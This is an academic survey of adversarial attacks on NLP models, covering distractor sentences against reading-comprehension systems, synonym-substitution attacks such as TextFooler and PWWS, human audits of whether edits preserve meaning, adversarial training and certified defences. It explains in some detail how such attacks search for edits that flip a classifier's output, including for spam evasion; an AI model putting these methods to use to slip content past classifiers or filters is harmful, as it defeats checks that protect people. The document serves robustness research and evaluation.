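An edited text can keep the meaning of every sentence, the correct answer or class, or its usefulness to whoever wrote it. Keeping one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of classifying passages as modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but can change its correct class. It is easier to change the meaning and keep the class. A negative film review that complains about the acting is still negative if an edit moves the complaint to the script.

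How much of the meaning an edit must preserve depends on the task. Jin and colleagues compare classifying reviews with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If a kid with a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Changing "kid" to "girl" would not change whether most film reviews are positive or negative, but it changes the correct answer in this entailment example.

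Jia and Liang claim only that AddSent leaves the correct answer unchanged. In one example, the altered paragraph includes an invented claim that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. This would be unacceptable in an encyclopedia, but it is acceptable in a comprehension test because it doesn't change the answer to the question.

*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* makes a stronger claim that covers all three. Bin Liang and colleagues want an altered text to be "utility-preserving". It must keep its meaning, stay easy for people to classify, and still serve its purpose, as their spam message does.

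The forged fact that gave the Lionceau aircraft a film role is a good test of the claim that the edits keep the meaning. The text still belongs to its original class, but its meaning has changed, since a reader who believes the added sentence now believes something false. Here the group use a weaker standard and write that a forged fact doesn't hurt the text's "primary semantics", which amounts to little more than keeping the class.

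Some of the group's other edits keep the meaning, such as changing "film" to "flim", which a reader still understands. But removing "British" from "seven-part British television series" loses a fact, even though the class is the same.

### How people did with a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang gave the original and altered paragraphs to crowdworkers, who copied the answer out of the text. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one answer at random. These are the F1 scores, next to the averages for the sixteen models:

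| | Humans | Sixteen models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 36.4 |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 46.6 |

A fall of 13.1 points under AddSent looks bad for an attack that should leave people unaffected. But AddSent scores each question by the worst answer to any version of the paragraph, and each version had its own three workers. Suppose that a group of workers errs 5 percent of the time for reasons that have nothing to do with the added sentence. The chance that at least one of five independent groups errs is

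$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The score would fall from 95 to 77 even if all five groups had read the original paragraph.

Questions with at least one approved sentence had a little over three on average. As a rough estimate, if the 7.4 points that people lost on the original paragraphs were complete and independent misses, taking the worst answer would lower the human score to about 81 even if the distractor sentences had no effect. That is close to the measured 79.5. Assuming independence overstates this effect, though, because an ambiguous question will probably confuse every group that reads it, so asking more groups adds few new errors.

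AddOneSent avoids the problem because it uses only one sentence per question. People lost 3.4 points under it, while the models lost 28.8. The other 9.7 points that people lost under AddSent come from taking the worst answer, which reflects both ordinary mistakes and any wordings that are more confusing. If the workers saw the same 1,000 questions as the models, about 213 had no added sentence, so the loss on the rest was nearer 4.3 points, which is still small.

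Jia and Liang also looked at the questions that people answered correctly at first but got wrong under attack. Only 27.3 percent of these wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6 percent for the four main models, so most of the human errors were ordinary mistakes about the original text. The added sentences did mislead some workers, but it's unclear from the figures whether they were hurrying or a few of the sentences were ambiguous.

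### What 23 students noticed

Bin Liang's group tested their edits on 23 students at their own university who knew nothing about the project. Each student received 20 texts, half of them altered, without knowing which. The students classified every text and marked any place they thought someone had modified. Their classifications were correct for 94.2 percent of the original texts and 94.8 percent of the altered ones.

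That makes 230 judgments of each kind. If they were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, small enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a loss of 2 or 3 points. The real margin is wider because the judgments came from only 23 people, and the group don't say how many different texts they used or how they chose them. The study is still big enough to compare the students with the network, since the students got about 95 percent right and the network misclassified all 26 altered texts in the group's own evaluation.

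However, choosing the right class is a weak test of meaning. A student could believe that the Lionceau appeared in a romantic film and still put it under Means of Transportation. The study supports the claim that the edits preserve the class, but it provides little evidence about whether they preserve the rest of the meaning.

The students marked 240 places as modified, but only 12 of these were real edits. The altered texts contained 594 edits, so the students found 2 percent of them. Some DBpedia descriptions are clumsy even before editing. The one of *Maisie*, for example, contains a stray "In Mary C." Edits are easier to hide in text like that than in polished prose. The students were probably also reading in a second language, which may have made odd phrasing harder to spot.

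### Replacement rules that people approve

Both of the 2017 attacks needed people to write or correct the edits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, had a program find the edits and asked people only to approve them. The program looks for paraphrases that change a model's answer and turns them into search-and-replace rules:

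1. Translate a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which gives many paraphrases.
2. Drop the paraphrases that score too low for similarity, and keep the rest if they change the model's answer.
3. Turn each change into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the candidates include "What → Which" and "What [noun] → Which [noun]".
4. Drop any rule that gives equivalent sentences less than 90 percent of the time. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
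5. Choose a small set of rules that together cause as many mistakes as possible.
6. Show the rules to a person, who accepts or rejects each one.

The similarity score in step 2 comes from the translation models. If $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that translating the sentence $x$ there and back produces $x'$, the score is

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the paraphrase model splits its probability among them, so each one scores lower. Dividing each paraphrase's probability by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable across sentences.

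One rule for BiDAF doubled the question mark, which made 3 percent of its correct answers wrong. When "How long is the Rhine?" became "How long is the Rhine??", BiDAF's answer changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". This is oversensitivity, because the second question mark clearly doesn't change the meaning.

The human studies covered questions about pictures and the sentiment of film reviews, but not the reading comprehension rules. In one study, 26 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing judged 20 rules for each task. On average, they accepted 17.32 rules for the reviews but only 8.69 for the picture questions. One of the rules they rejected changes "on" to "in".

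Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the rules for reviews are easier to judge because they use fewer grammatical labels. Another likely reason is that a review can be changed more without altering its verdict. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted a rule that changes "is" to "was", as in "Ray Charles was legendary". The new tense changes the meaning, but the sentence is still praise.

The rules that experts accepted still changed 14.2 percent of the models' correct answers about pictures and 10.9 percent of their correct classifications of reviews. Rules that the same experts wrote themselves changed only 3.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

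### Automated synonym search

TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) searches for synonyms separately for each text, and no person checks the result. It ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence, skips function words such as "the", and tries synonyms for the rest in ranked order.

For each word, TextFooler takes the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It keeps the candidates with the same part of speech and tries each one in the text. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, measures how similar the new text is to the old, and TextFooler drops candidates whose similarity falls below a limit. If any remaining candidates change the classifier's answer, TextFooler uses the one among them that keeps the text most similar, and stops. Otherwise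 it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

In one film review, the characters are in "contrived situations" and "totally" estranged from reality. TextFooler replaced these words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction.

Jin and colleagues had native English speakers check 100 altered sentences from film reviews and 100 altered entailment examples, with two people doing each task. The labels they gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92 percent of the time for reviews and 85 percent for entailment. They also rated the two versions as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for entailment. The researchers still found errors, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where the original had "shows".

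### Audits of the swapped words

Other researchers soon doubted results like these. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) used both automatic measures and human judgments. It found that most attacks caused errors in the target models, but that the altered text was often unnatural and often no longer matched its original label.

Morris and colleagues thought part of the problem was asking judges whether two texts were similar, since people may say yes because only a few words differ, regardless of what those words mean. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70. On film-review sentences, where Jin's judges had given TextFooler 0.91 out of 1, it scored 3.37 out of 5.

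One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also consider the edited phrase negative.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replacement words to see why edits change meaning. One attack, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit, but "urge", a synonym for the sense of pushing for something, would not. Of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made in 4,140 news items, only 20.2 percent were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4 percent were synonyms in the wrong sense.

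TextFooler's word vectors gave even fewer true synonyms. Of the 30 words nearest to each word TextFooler replaced, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. The sentence encoder can't reliably remove the bad candidates, because it rated texts with antonyms about as similar to the original as texts with synonyms.

Chiang and Lee checked substitutions against WordNet instead of using human raters, with a program to predict which sense each word had in its sentence. They argue that a word WordNet doesn't list as a synonym is unlikely to be a valid replacement, and that some listed synonyms don't fit the sentence either. But a reader might accept "engineered" for "contrived" whether or not WordNet lists the pair.

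Human raters found that word swaps often change the meaning of a text. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, one at a time, in a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 13 percent of PWWS's swaps and 24 percent of TextFooler's reached "somewhat agree".

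Most attacks swap several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap is. If $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that swap $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, an attack with one swap has a 24 percent chance of being valid, and an attack with three swaps has a 1.4 percent chance. Averaged over the attacks in their sample, about 4 percent of TextFooler's successes would be valid, and about 1 percent of those from BAE, the attack with the lowest ratings. They therefore conclude that 96 to 99 percent of these adversarial examples don't preserve the meaning.

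The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are good or bad independently of one another. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but think it makes the estimate of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may be full of words with easy synonyms, so that good swaps occur together. In the extreme case, where every text has the same number of swaps and the good ones all fall in the same texts, 24 percent of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4 percent.

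A review can also keep its overall verdict when an edit changes the meaning of one phrase, but the estimate counts such a review as invalid. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured the verdict directly by surveying 378 people about short reviews of films and services that nine attacks had altered. People gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 88.78 percent of the original reviews and 71.86 percent of the altered ones. They mislabeled about 28 percent of the altered reviews, and the edits account for about 17 of those percentage points.

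Four of the attacks appear in both studies. The first column of figures comes from Hauser and colleagues, and the other two come from Dyrmishi and colleagues:

| Attack | Source of new words | Single swaps that keep the meaning (%) | Altered reviews labeled correctly (%) | Meaning kept (rated 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest word vectors | 24 | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13 | 74.8 | 2.09 |
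| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses | 7 | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| BAE | BERT's guesses | 3 | 55.4 | 1.7 |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order. TextFooler's 85.9 percent is not significantly lower than the figure for the originals, although its rating for preserving meaning is poor. It evidently often changes a review's meaning without changing whether the review is positive or negative, which would explain why Jin's judges agreed on the labels while Morris's doubted that the meaning was preserved.

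Human readers gave BAE's altered reviews the right label only slightly more than half the time. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" often fit equally well. The search keeps only the edits that change the classifier's answer, which favors words that reverse the review's meaning. When an edit does reverse the meaning, the classifier is right to change its answer and the attack has failed.

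People also noticed the edits much more often than Bin Liang's students had. They thought 60 percent of the altered reviews were computer-generated, compared with 21 percent of the originals, and they picked out 45 percent of the changed words in the altered reviews they suspected. Native speakers were no more suspicious than people with professional English, so it may not have mattered much that English was the students' second language. The students more likely noticed less because a person had written the edits they saw. The survey covered only word replacement, and Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that people may perceive insertions and deletions differently.

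### Stricter limits on the search

Because the similarity limits let so many bad swaps through, Morris and colleagues tightened them until people agreed the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but both Morris's and Hauser's groups give it as 0.5, so the audits describe a looser attack than the original paper does.

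Under the new limits, the ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews, but TextFooler usually failed to fool the models. Its success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent, and on every dataset it fell by at least 71 percentage points. Much of TextFooler's earlier success had therefore depended on swaps that the new limits exclude.

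Hauser and colleagues object that these limits are too strict. Morris's group set them where the average rating reached "agree", which also excludes many less similar swaps that individual raters accepted. If they are right, the stricter search misses some valid attacks. Hauser's group also tried a milder limit, a minimum word similarity of 0.5, on attack methods that had no such limit. PWWS's success rate on news items still fell from 65 to 16 percent, and BERT-Attack's fell from 79 to 21 percent.

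Chiang and Lee object that the surviving edits are often ungrammatical. A very high similarity threshold favors replacing a word with another form of the same word, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. They took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form, but the tool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. Morris's group had reported no new grammatical errors, but they had used LanguageTool both to filter the edits and to count the errors.

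One of the surviving edits changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommends buying the soundtrack instead, and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. The plural is slightly odd, but no reader would take the sentence as a recommendation to see the film, so at least some valid swaps fool the model.

### Human checks in papers from 2025

Researchers still differ in how they check newer attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that four human judges found its altered texts natural and close in meaning to the originals. *destroR* (2025), which tests attacks on models for Bangla, relies on an automatic similarity score. The paper warns that this score can be too high for very short texts and that people have not yet checked the examples.

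Automatic and human scores diverged widely for one entry in a 2024 competition. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes the attack, which replaced words with a language model's suggestions and could also delete words. It was effective against the classifiers, but human judges found that only 7 percent of the checked texts kept their meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. This was the lowest human score in the competition, so it isn't typical. Nearly all the checked texts were also aimed at a model already trained on attacks, which may have pushed the search towards more drastic edits.

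*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review research papers, shows two altered versions of a sentence about a model for "implicit relation discovery". TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", and BERT-Attack replaced "implicit" with "explicit". "Paragon" is easier to notice, but a reader can guess what it stands for, whereas "explicit" reads naturally and reverses the claim. The study also asked 31 graduate students about the quality of the reviews and how noticeable such edits are.

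## What training on attack examples repairs

An obvious remedy for an attack is to add altered examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this with BiDAF Single. SQuAD's training set has 87,599 questions, and paying workers to correct a distractor sentence for each would have cost too much, so they used the raw sentences from AddSent's three automatic steps. They trained one copy of the network from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and a control copy on the original examples alone. These are the F1 scores:

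| Test | Original training data | With AddSent sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining on attack examples doubled the model's AddSent score and lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs by less than a point. AddSentMod makes superficial changes to AddSent, putting the distractor sentence at the start of the paragraph and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". A model that had learned to check whether a sentence is about the right person and year should cope with both changes. The retrained model gained only 4.9 points on AddSentMod, compared with 35.6 on AddSent.

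Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence, where every distractor appeared, and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. The model probably combined these cues, since ignoring every last sentence would have lowered its score by more than 0.7 points on ordinary paragraphs, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

### AddSentDiverse

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both accidental regularities that the model may have learned from the altered examples. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor sentence at a random place in the paragraph. It also picks the fake answer at random from all the answers of the same type in SQuAD's training data, instead of using a fixed list. If the correct answer is a city, for example, the fake answer could be any other city that answers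 a question in that data.

They tested this on a stronger version of BiDAF, which in January 2018 had the third-highest score of any single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. Altered examples made up 20 percent of the training data. The columns of this table show what the model trained on, and the figures are F1 scores:

| Test | Original data | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
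| Original paragraphs | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor first | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (first, new fake answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The middle column separates the two changes that AddSentMod makes at once. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned the distractor's position. A model that Wang and Bansal trained with the distractor always first had the reverse weakness, scoring 79.81 with the distractor first and 60.22 with it last.

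The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same on all four attacks. It scored slightly lower than the AddSent-trained model on AddSent, as expected if it could no longer rely on position.

The model trained on altered examples still scored 6.5 points lower under AddSent than on ordinary paragraphs. Wang and Bansal thought this was partly because word vectors don't separate antonyms from synonyms. They therefore used WordNet to mark each word in the question that had a synonym or antonym in the paragraph, and vice versa. The marks raised the model's AddSent score by 2.0 points, to 78.91. They raised the score by 2.2 points when the model was trained without altered examples, so the figures don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the marks improve robustness only in combination with training on such examples.

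About 63.7 percent of the final model's remaining errors were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In a third of the errors, the model took its answer from the distractor sentence, mostly where AddSent had swapped a name or where the sentence was malformed and actually answered the question.

However, all four attacks in the table build their sentences with the same rules. Each distractor repeats most of the question with a few words swapped, so a model could do well by ignoring any sentence of that kind. The experiment shows that the model no longer depends on position or on particular fake answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do against distractors that people write freely.

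Training against a different kind of attack helped much less. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes training BERT on examples with word vectors shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss, much as the fast gradient sign method shifts pixels. The shift was recomputed for every batch so that the model could not memorize it. BERT's score rose from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions, from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. The small gains on the attacks are not surprising, because tiny shifts that leave the answer unchanged teach a model to be less sensitive. AddSent exploits overstability, so a model needs to become more sensitive to a changed name or date.

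### Questions that people made unanswerable

SQuAD 2.0 keeps the original questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraph does not answer, so a model also has to decide whether the text supports any answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a model that picks a nearby name of the right kind will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act. In a check of 100 of these questions, 93 were unanswerable.

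To compare these human-written questions with rule-made ones, the researchers also used AddSent's word swaps to produce unanswerable questions. They trained and tested three models on each kind, using the same articles for both. The best model scored 89.6 F1 on the rule-made questions and 67.6 on the human-written ones. The other two scored 84.8 on the former and 62.6 and 64.8 on the latter. People scored 89.0 on the human-written questions.

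In each case the models were trained and tested on the same kind of question. This training made the rule-generated questions easy, but the human-written ones stayed hard. A few rules leave a pattern that a model can learn, while people vary their edits much more. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the workers had marked, so the models were still choosing spans of the right type.

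Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 remain vulnerable to distractor sentences, even though their training includes rejecting near misses. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) trained BERT and two similar models on SQuAD 2.0 and attacked the answerable questions with an automated version of AddOneSent. The average F1 score fell from 83.3 to 55.4. It fell less, from 86.2 to 65.5, when the models had instead trained on a version of SQuAD whose unanswerable questions were ordinary questions paired with unsuitable paragraphs.

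The models seem to have learned a new shortcut from the human-written questions. According to Tran and Kretchmar, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 tends to return "no answer" as soon as it finds a sentence that resembles the question but contradicts it, even if another sentence contains the answer. They tested this with a cruder distractor that keeps the question's wording and inserts "not". For a question about the water body to the east, for example, the distractor names one "found to the not east". The score fell to 29.7.

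They suspected that the models had learned to treat every question as having at most one answer. They therefore added a second, synthetic answer to about a fifth of the answerable training questions and changed the loss function. The new models scored 68.5 under AddOneSent and 62.0 with the inserted "not". Changing the loss function alone gave no protection, so the improvement came from the synthetic answers. But the score on answerable questions without an attack fell from 83.3 to 78.4, a much larger drop than BiDAF's after its retraining.

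### An ELECTRA model that nearly closes the gap

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, reported that training had almost eliminated the effect of AddSent on ELECTRA-base, a language model from 2020 with 110 million parameters. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 |
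| With AddSent examples added | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| With contrastive training as well | 90.73 | 89.89 |

Nearly all of the gain came from adding 1,779 AddSent examples to the training data. The contrastive training uses a program to find other names, dates and places in the paragraph of the same type as the correct answer. It then trains the model to give the correct answer a higher score than these rivals. If $S$ is the model's score for the correct span and $S_1,\dots,S_N$ are its scores for up to five rivals, the extra loss is

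$$-\log\frac{e^{S}}{e^{S}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{S_i}}$$

This loss is small only when the correct span scores clearly higher than every other candidate span. It targets a real weakness, but it added only 1.5 points under AddSent.

The result depends on how the researchers separated training examples from test examples, which the paper doesn't explain. One of its error tables covers 3,560 AddSent examples, the size of the whole public release. The 1,779 training examples are almost exactly half of that, which suggests that the researchers split the release in two.

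A random split would not keep the two halves independent, because the release contains several versions of most questions, with the same paragraph and answer. If a question has four versions and one is in the test half, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training half is about 7 in 8. The model could then have learned the answer from that version without learning anything about distractors. Assigning all versions of a question to the same half would avoid this.

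The ordinary SQuAD examples may overlap with the test questions too. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report using 10,570 of them in the training mix, which is exactly the size of SQuAD's development set. Jia and Liang drew their 1,000 questions from that set, and the new study measures its SQuAD scores on it. Training on it would explain why the SQuAD score rose by 4.5 points when BiDAF's had fallen slightly. But a smaller version of ELECTRA lost 15 points on SQuAD after the same kind of training, which is some evidence against this explanation. The matching number is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't prove an overlap.

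Even with a clean split, the study would show only that a model can learn to withstand AddSent by training on it. BiDAF had already been trained to do that in 2017, and most of its gain disappeared when the added sentence moved to the front. The new study has no such test, and the researchers leave even AddOneSent to future work. In one relevant experiment, they added 715 distractors of four other kinds to the training data, and the AddSent score fell from 88.43 to 86.12. They suggest that the extra examples diluted the training, as one would expect if the high score came from familiarity with one attack.

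### Guaranteeing the class for every allowed substitution

A classifier that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. For word substitution, researchers have therefore tried to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. They fix a list of allowed replacements for each word in the text and calculate how much any combination of them could change the classifier's output. If even the worst-case output gives the same class, they can guarantee that no combination of these replacements will change it.

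Take an invented classifier that gives each word a score, adds up the scores and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "great film, slow start":

| Word | Allowed words and their scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| great | great +2.0, good +1.5, fine +1.1 | +1.1 |
| film | film 0.0, movie +0.1 | 0.0 |
| slow | slow −0.5, sluggish −0.9 | −0.9 |
| start | start 0.0, opening +0.1 | 0.0 |

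The original review scores 1.5. We don't have to test all 24 possible combinations, because no total can be lower than the sum of the lowest scores for each word, which is 0.2. Since that is above zero, the classifier will label all 24 versions positive. If the list for "great" also included "decent", with a score of 0.7, the lowest total would be −0.2, and we could no longer guarantee that every version would be labeled positive.

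Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) did this for neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They allowed up to eight substitutes per word, chosen using word vectors that keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to exclude substitutes that made the text too unlikely. A typical IMDB film review had about $10^{31}$ allowed versions, too many to test individually.

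Their method, interval bound propagation, starts with the word vectors. If $S_i$ is the set of allowed words at position $i$ and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector of word $w$, that number must lie between

$$\ell_{ij}=\min_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j \quad\text{and}\quad u_{ij}=\max_{w\in S_i}\phi(w)_j$$

The method then uses these limits to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit in the next layer could take, and repeats this layer by layer to the output. This takes little more computation than running the network normally.

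The limits are often wider than necessary. Suppose two allowed words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network adds the two numbers in each vector. The sum is 1 for either word, but the method uses only the range of each number, 0 to 1, so it puts the sum between 0 and 2. A classifier may therefore be safe on a text even when the method can't prove it.

To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues made the worst case part of the training. If $f$ is the ordinary loss on an example and $u$ is the calculated upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions, they minimized

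$$(1-\kappa)\,f+\kappa\,u$$

They gradually raised $\kappa$ from zero while widening the limits. The network learned weights and adjusted word vectors that gave tighter limits.

When an attacker chose the word substitutions, a normally trained model classified only 8 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly. Adding altered reviews to the training data raised this to 35 percent, and training on the worst case raised it to 75 percent. On textual entailment, the figures were 41, 71 and 75 percent. Altered examples probably helped more there because the attacker could change only one short sentence, which has far fewer possible versions than a long review, so the training examples could cover a larger share of them.

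These networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use for BERT. A different method in the paper guaranteed the right class for 76.45 percent of IMDB reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews.

Another approach avoids calculations inside the network, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models. The classifier sees only a random selection of the words, many times over, and the most frequent class wins. If a text has $n$ words, each selection keeps $s$ of them and the attacker has replaced $d$, then the chance that a selection contains none of the replaced words is

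$$\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

If a text has 100 words and each selection keeps 10, an attacker who replaces 3 words leaves about 73 percent of the selections unchanged. The attack can therefore change the result for at most 27 percent of them. If the classifier chose the right class for 80 percent of the selections before the attack, it will still choose it for at least 53 percent, and that class will win by majority. The argument assumes a limit on how many words the attacker replaces, but it doesn't need a list of which words they may use.

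### The 2026 figures

The newest of these methods limits how strongly a network can respond to changes in its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculated an upper limit $M_{ij}$ on how steeply output $i$ can change with input number $j$, and trained the network to keep these limits small. In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added limits $T_{ijk}$ on the curvature, which is how quickly the steepness itself can change. If a substitution changes the input by $\delta$, they show that the output $F_i$ changes by at most

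$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The formula doesn't provide the tighter guarantee that Bouri and colleagues describe. The first sum was already a valid limit in the 2025 paper, because $M$ limits the steepness everywhere, and adding a second sum that is never negative can't tighten it. Any benefit must come from training the network to have less curvature.

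Their best result is for a word-level network like Kim's that sorts questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7 percent, 23.4 points more than the 2025 method. They got this figure by running an attack that searches for damaging substitutions and counting how often it failed, not from the formula. A certificate would show that no damaging substitution exists, but the attack could have missed some.

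The 90.7 percent also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on all unaltered texts fell from 72.6 percent with normal training to 63.3 percent, so it would classify about 57 percent of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 method scored 67.3 percent under the same attack and 72.8 percent on unaltered texts. If the 67.3 percent also excludes texts misclassified before the attack, the 2025 method classifies about 49 percent of all texts correctly under attack, and the newer method is better. If it covers all texts, the 2025 method is better by about 10 points.

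The second reading is quite possible. The table's figures for the older method on IMDB match those in the 2025 paper, so Bouri and colleagues probably copied them. None of the older defences scores higher under attack than on unaltered texts, but the new method does in ten of its twelve results. Its results on IMDB with a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word, are more convincing. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.7 points, to 88.4 percent, and the network still classified at least 85.6 percent of reviews correctly under each of three attacks.

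### What a list of synonyms leaves out

A guarantee covers only the substitutions on the defender's list, and an attacker can use others. Most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which Bouri and Saoud consider unrealistic. The misspelling "flim", which made a classifier mistake a film for a company, would not be on a synonym list.

The guarantee also excludes insertions and deletions, because the calculation compares texts of the same length, word by word. Bouri and colleagues name deletion as a limitation of their method. Insertion matters more for the 2017 attack on classifiers, which relied on it most. Distractor sentences in reading comprehension are even harder to cover, because nobody can list every sentence an attacker might add.

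A longer list doesn't necessarily make a better classifier. Chiang and Lee found that few of the nearest neighbours in word vectors like those Jia and colleagues used are real synonyms. If a list contains words with a different meaning, the guarantee requires the classifier to ignore that difference. The random selection of words makes this problem worse because it allows any replacement. Its guarantee requires overstability, the fault that AddSent was designed to expose. For example, a classifier with a guarantee for three replaced words must still classify a review as positive after someone changes "excellent" to "terrible", "loved" to "hated" and "best" to "worst".

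## How later models handle distracting text and swapped words

Models also became much better at resisting AddSent without training on attack examples. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compared ReasoNet Ensemble, which had the highest original score of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, with two later models. BERT-Base and XLNet-Base had first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and only then trained on SQuAD. These are the F1 scores:

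| Test | ReasoNet Ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the error (100 minus the F1 score) fell from 61 to 31 under AddSent and from 50 to 23 under AddOneSent. The error on ordinary paragraphs fell less, from 19 to 11. The gap between ordinary and attacked paragraphs therefore shrank from 42 points to 20 for AddSent and from 31 to 12 for AddOneSent. Most of this progress came with BERT.

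ReasoNet was about 40 points behind people under both attacks, and XLNet-Base was 10 to 12 points behind. Adding a single random distractor sentence still lowered XLNet-Base's score by 12 points, compared with 3.4 points for people.

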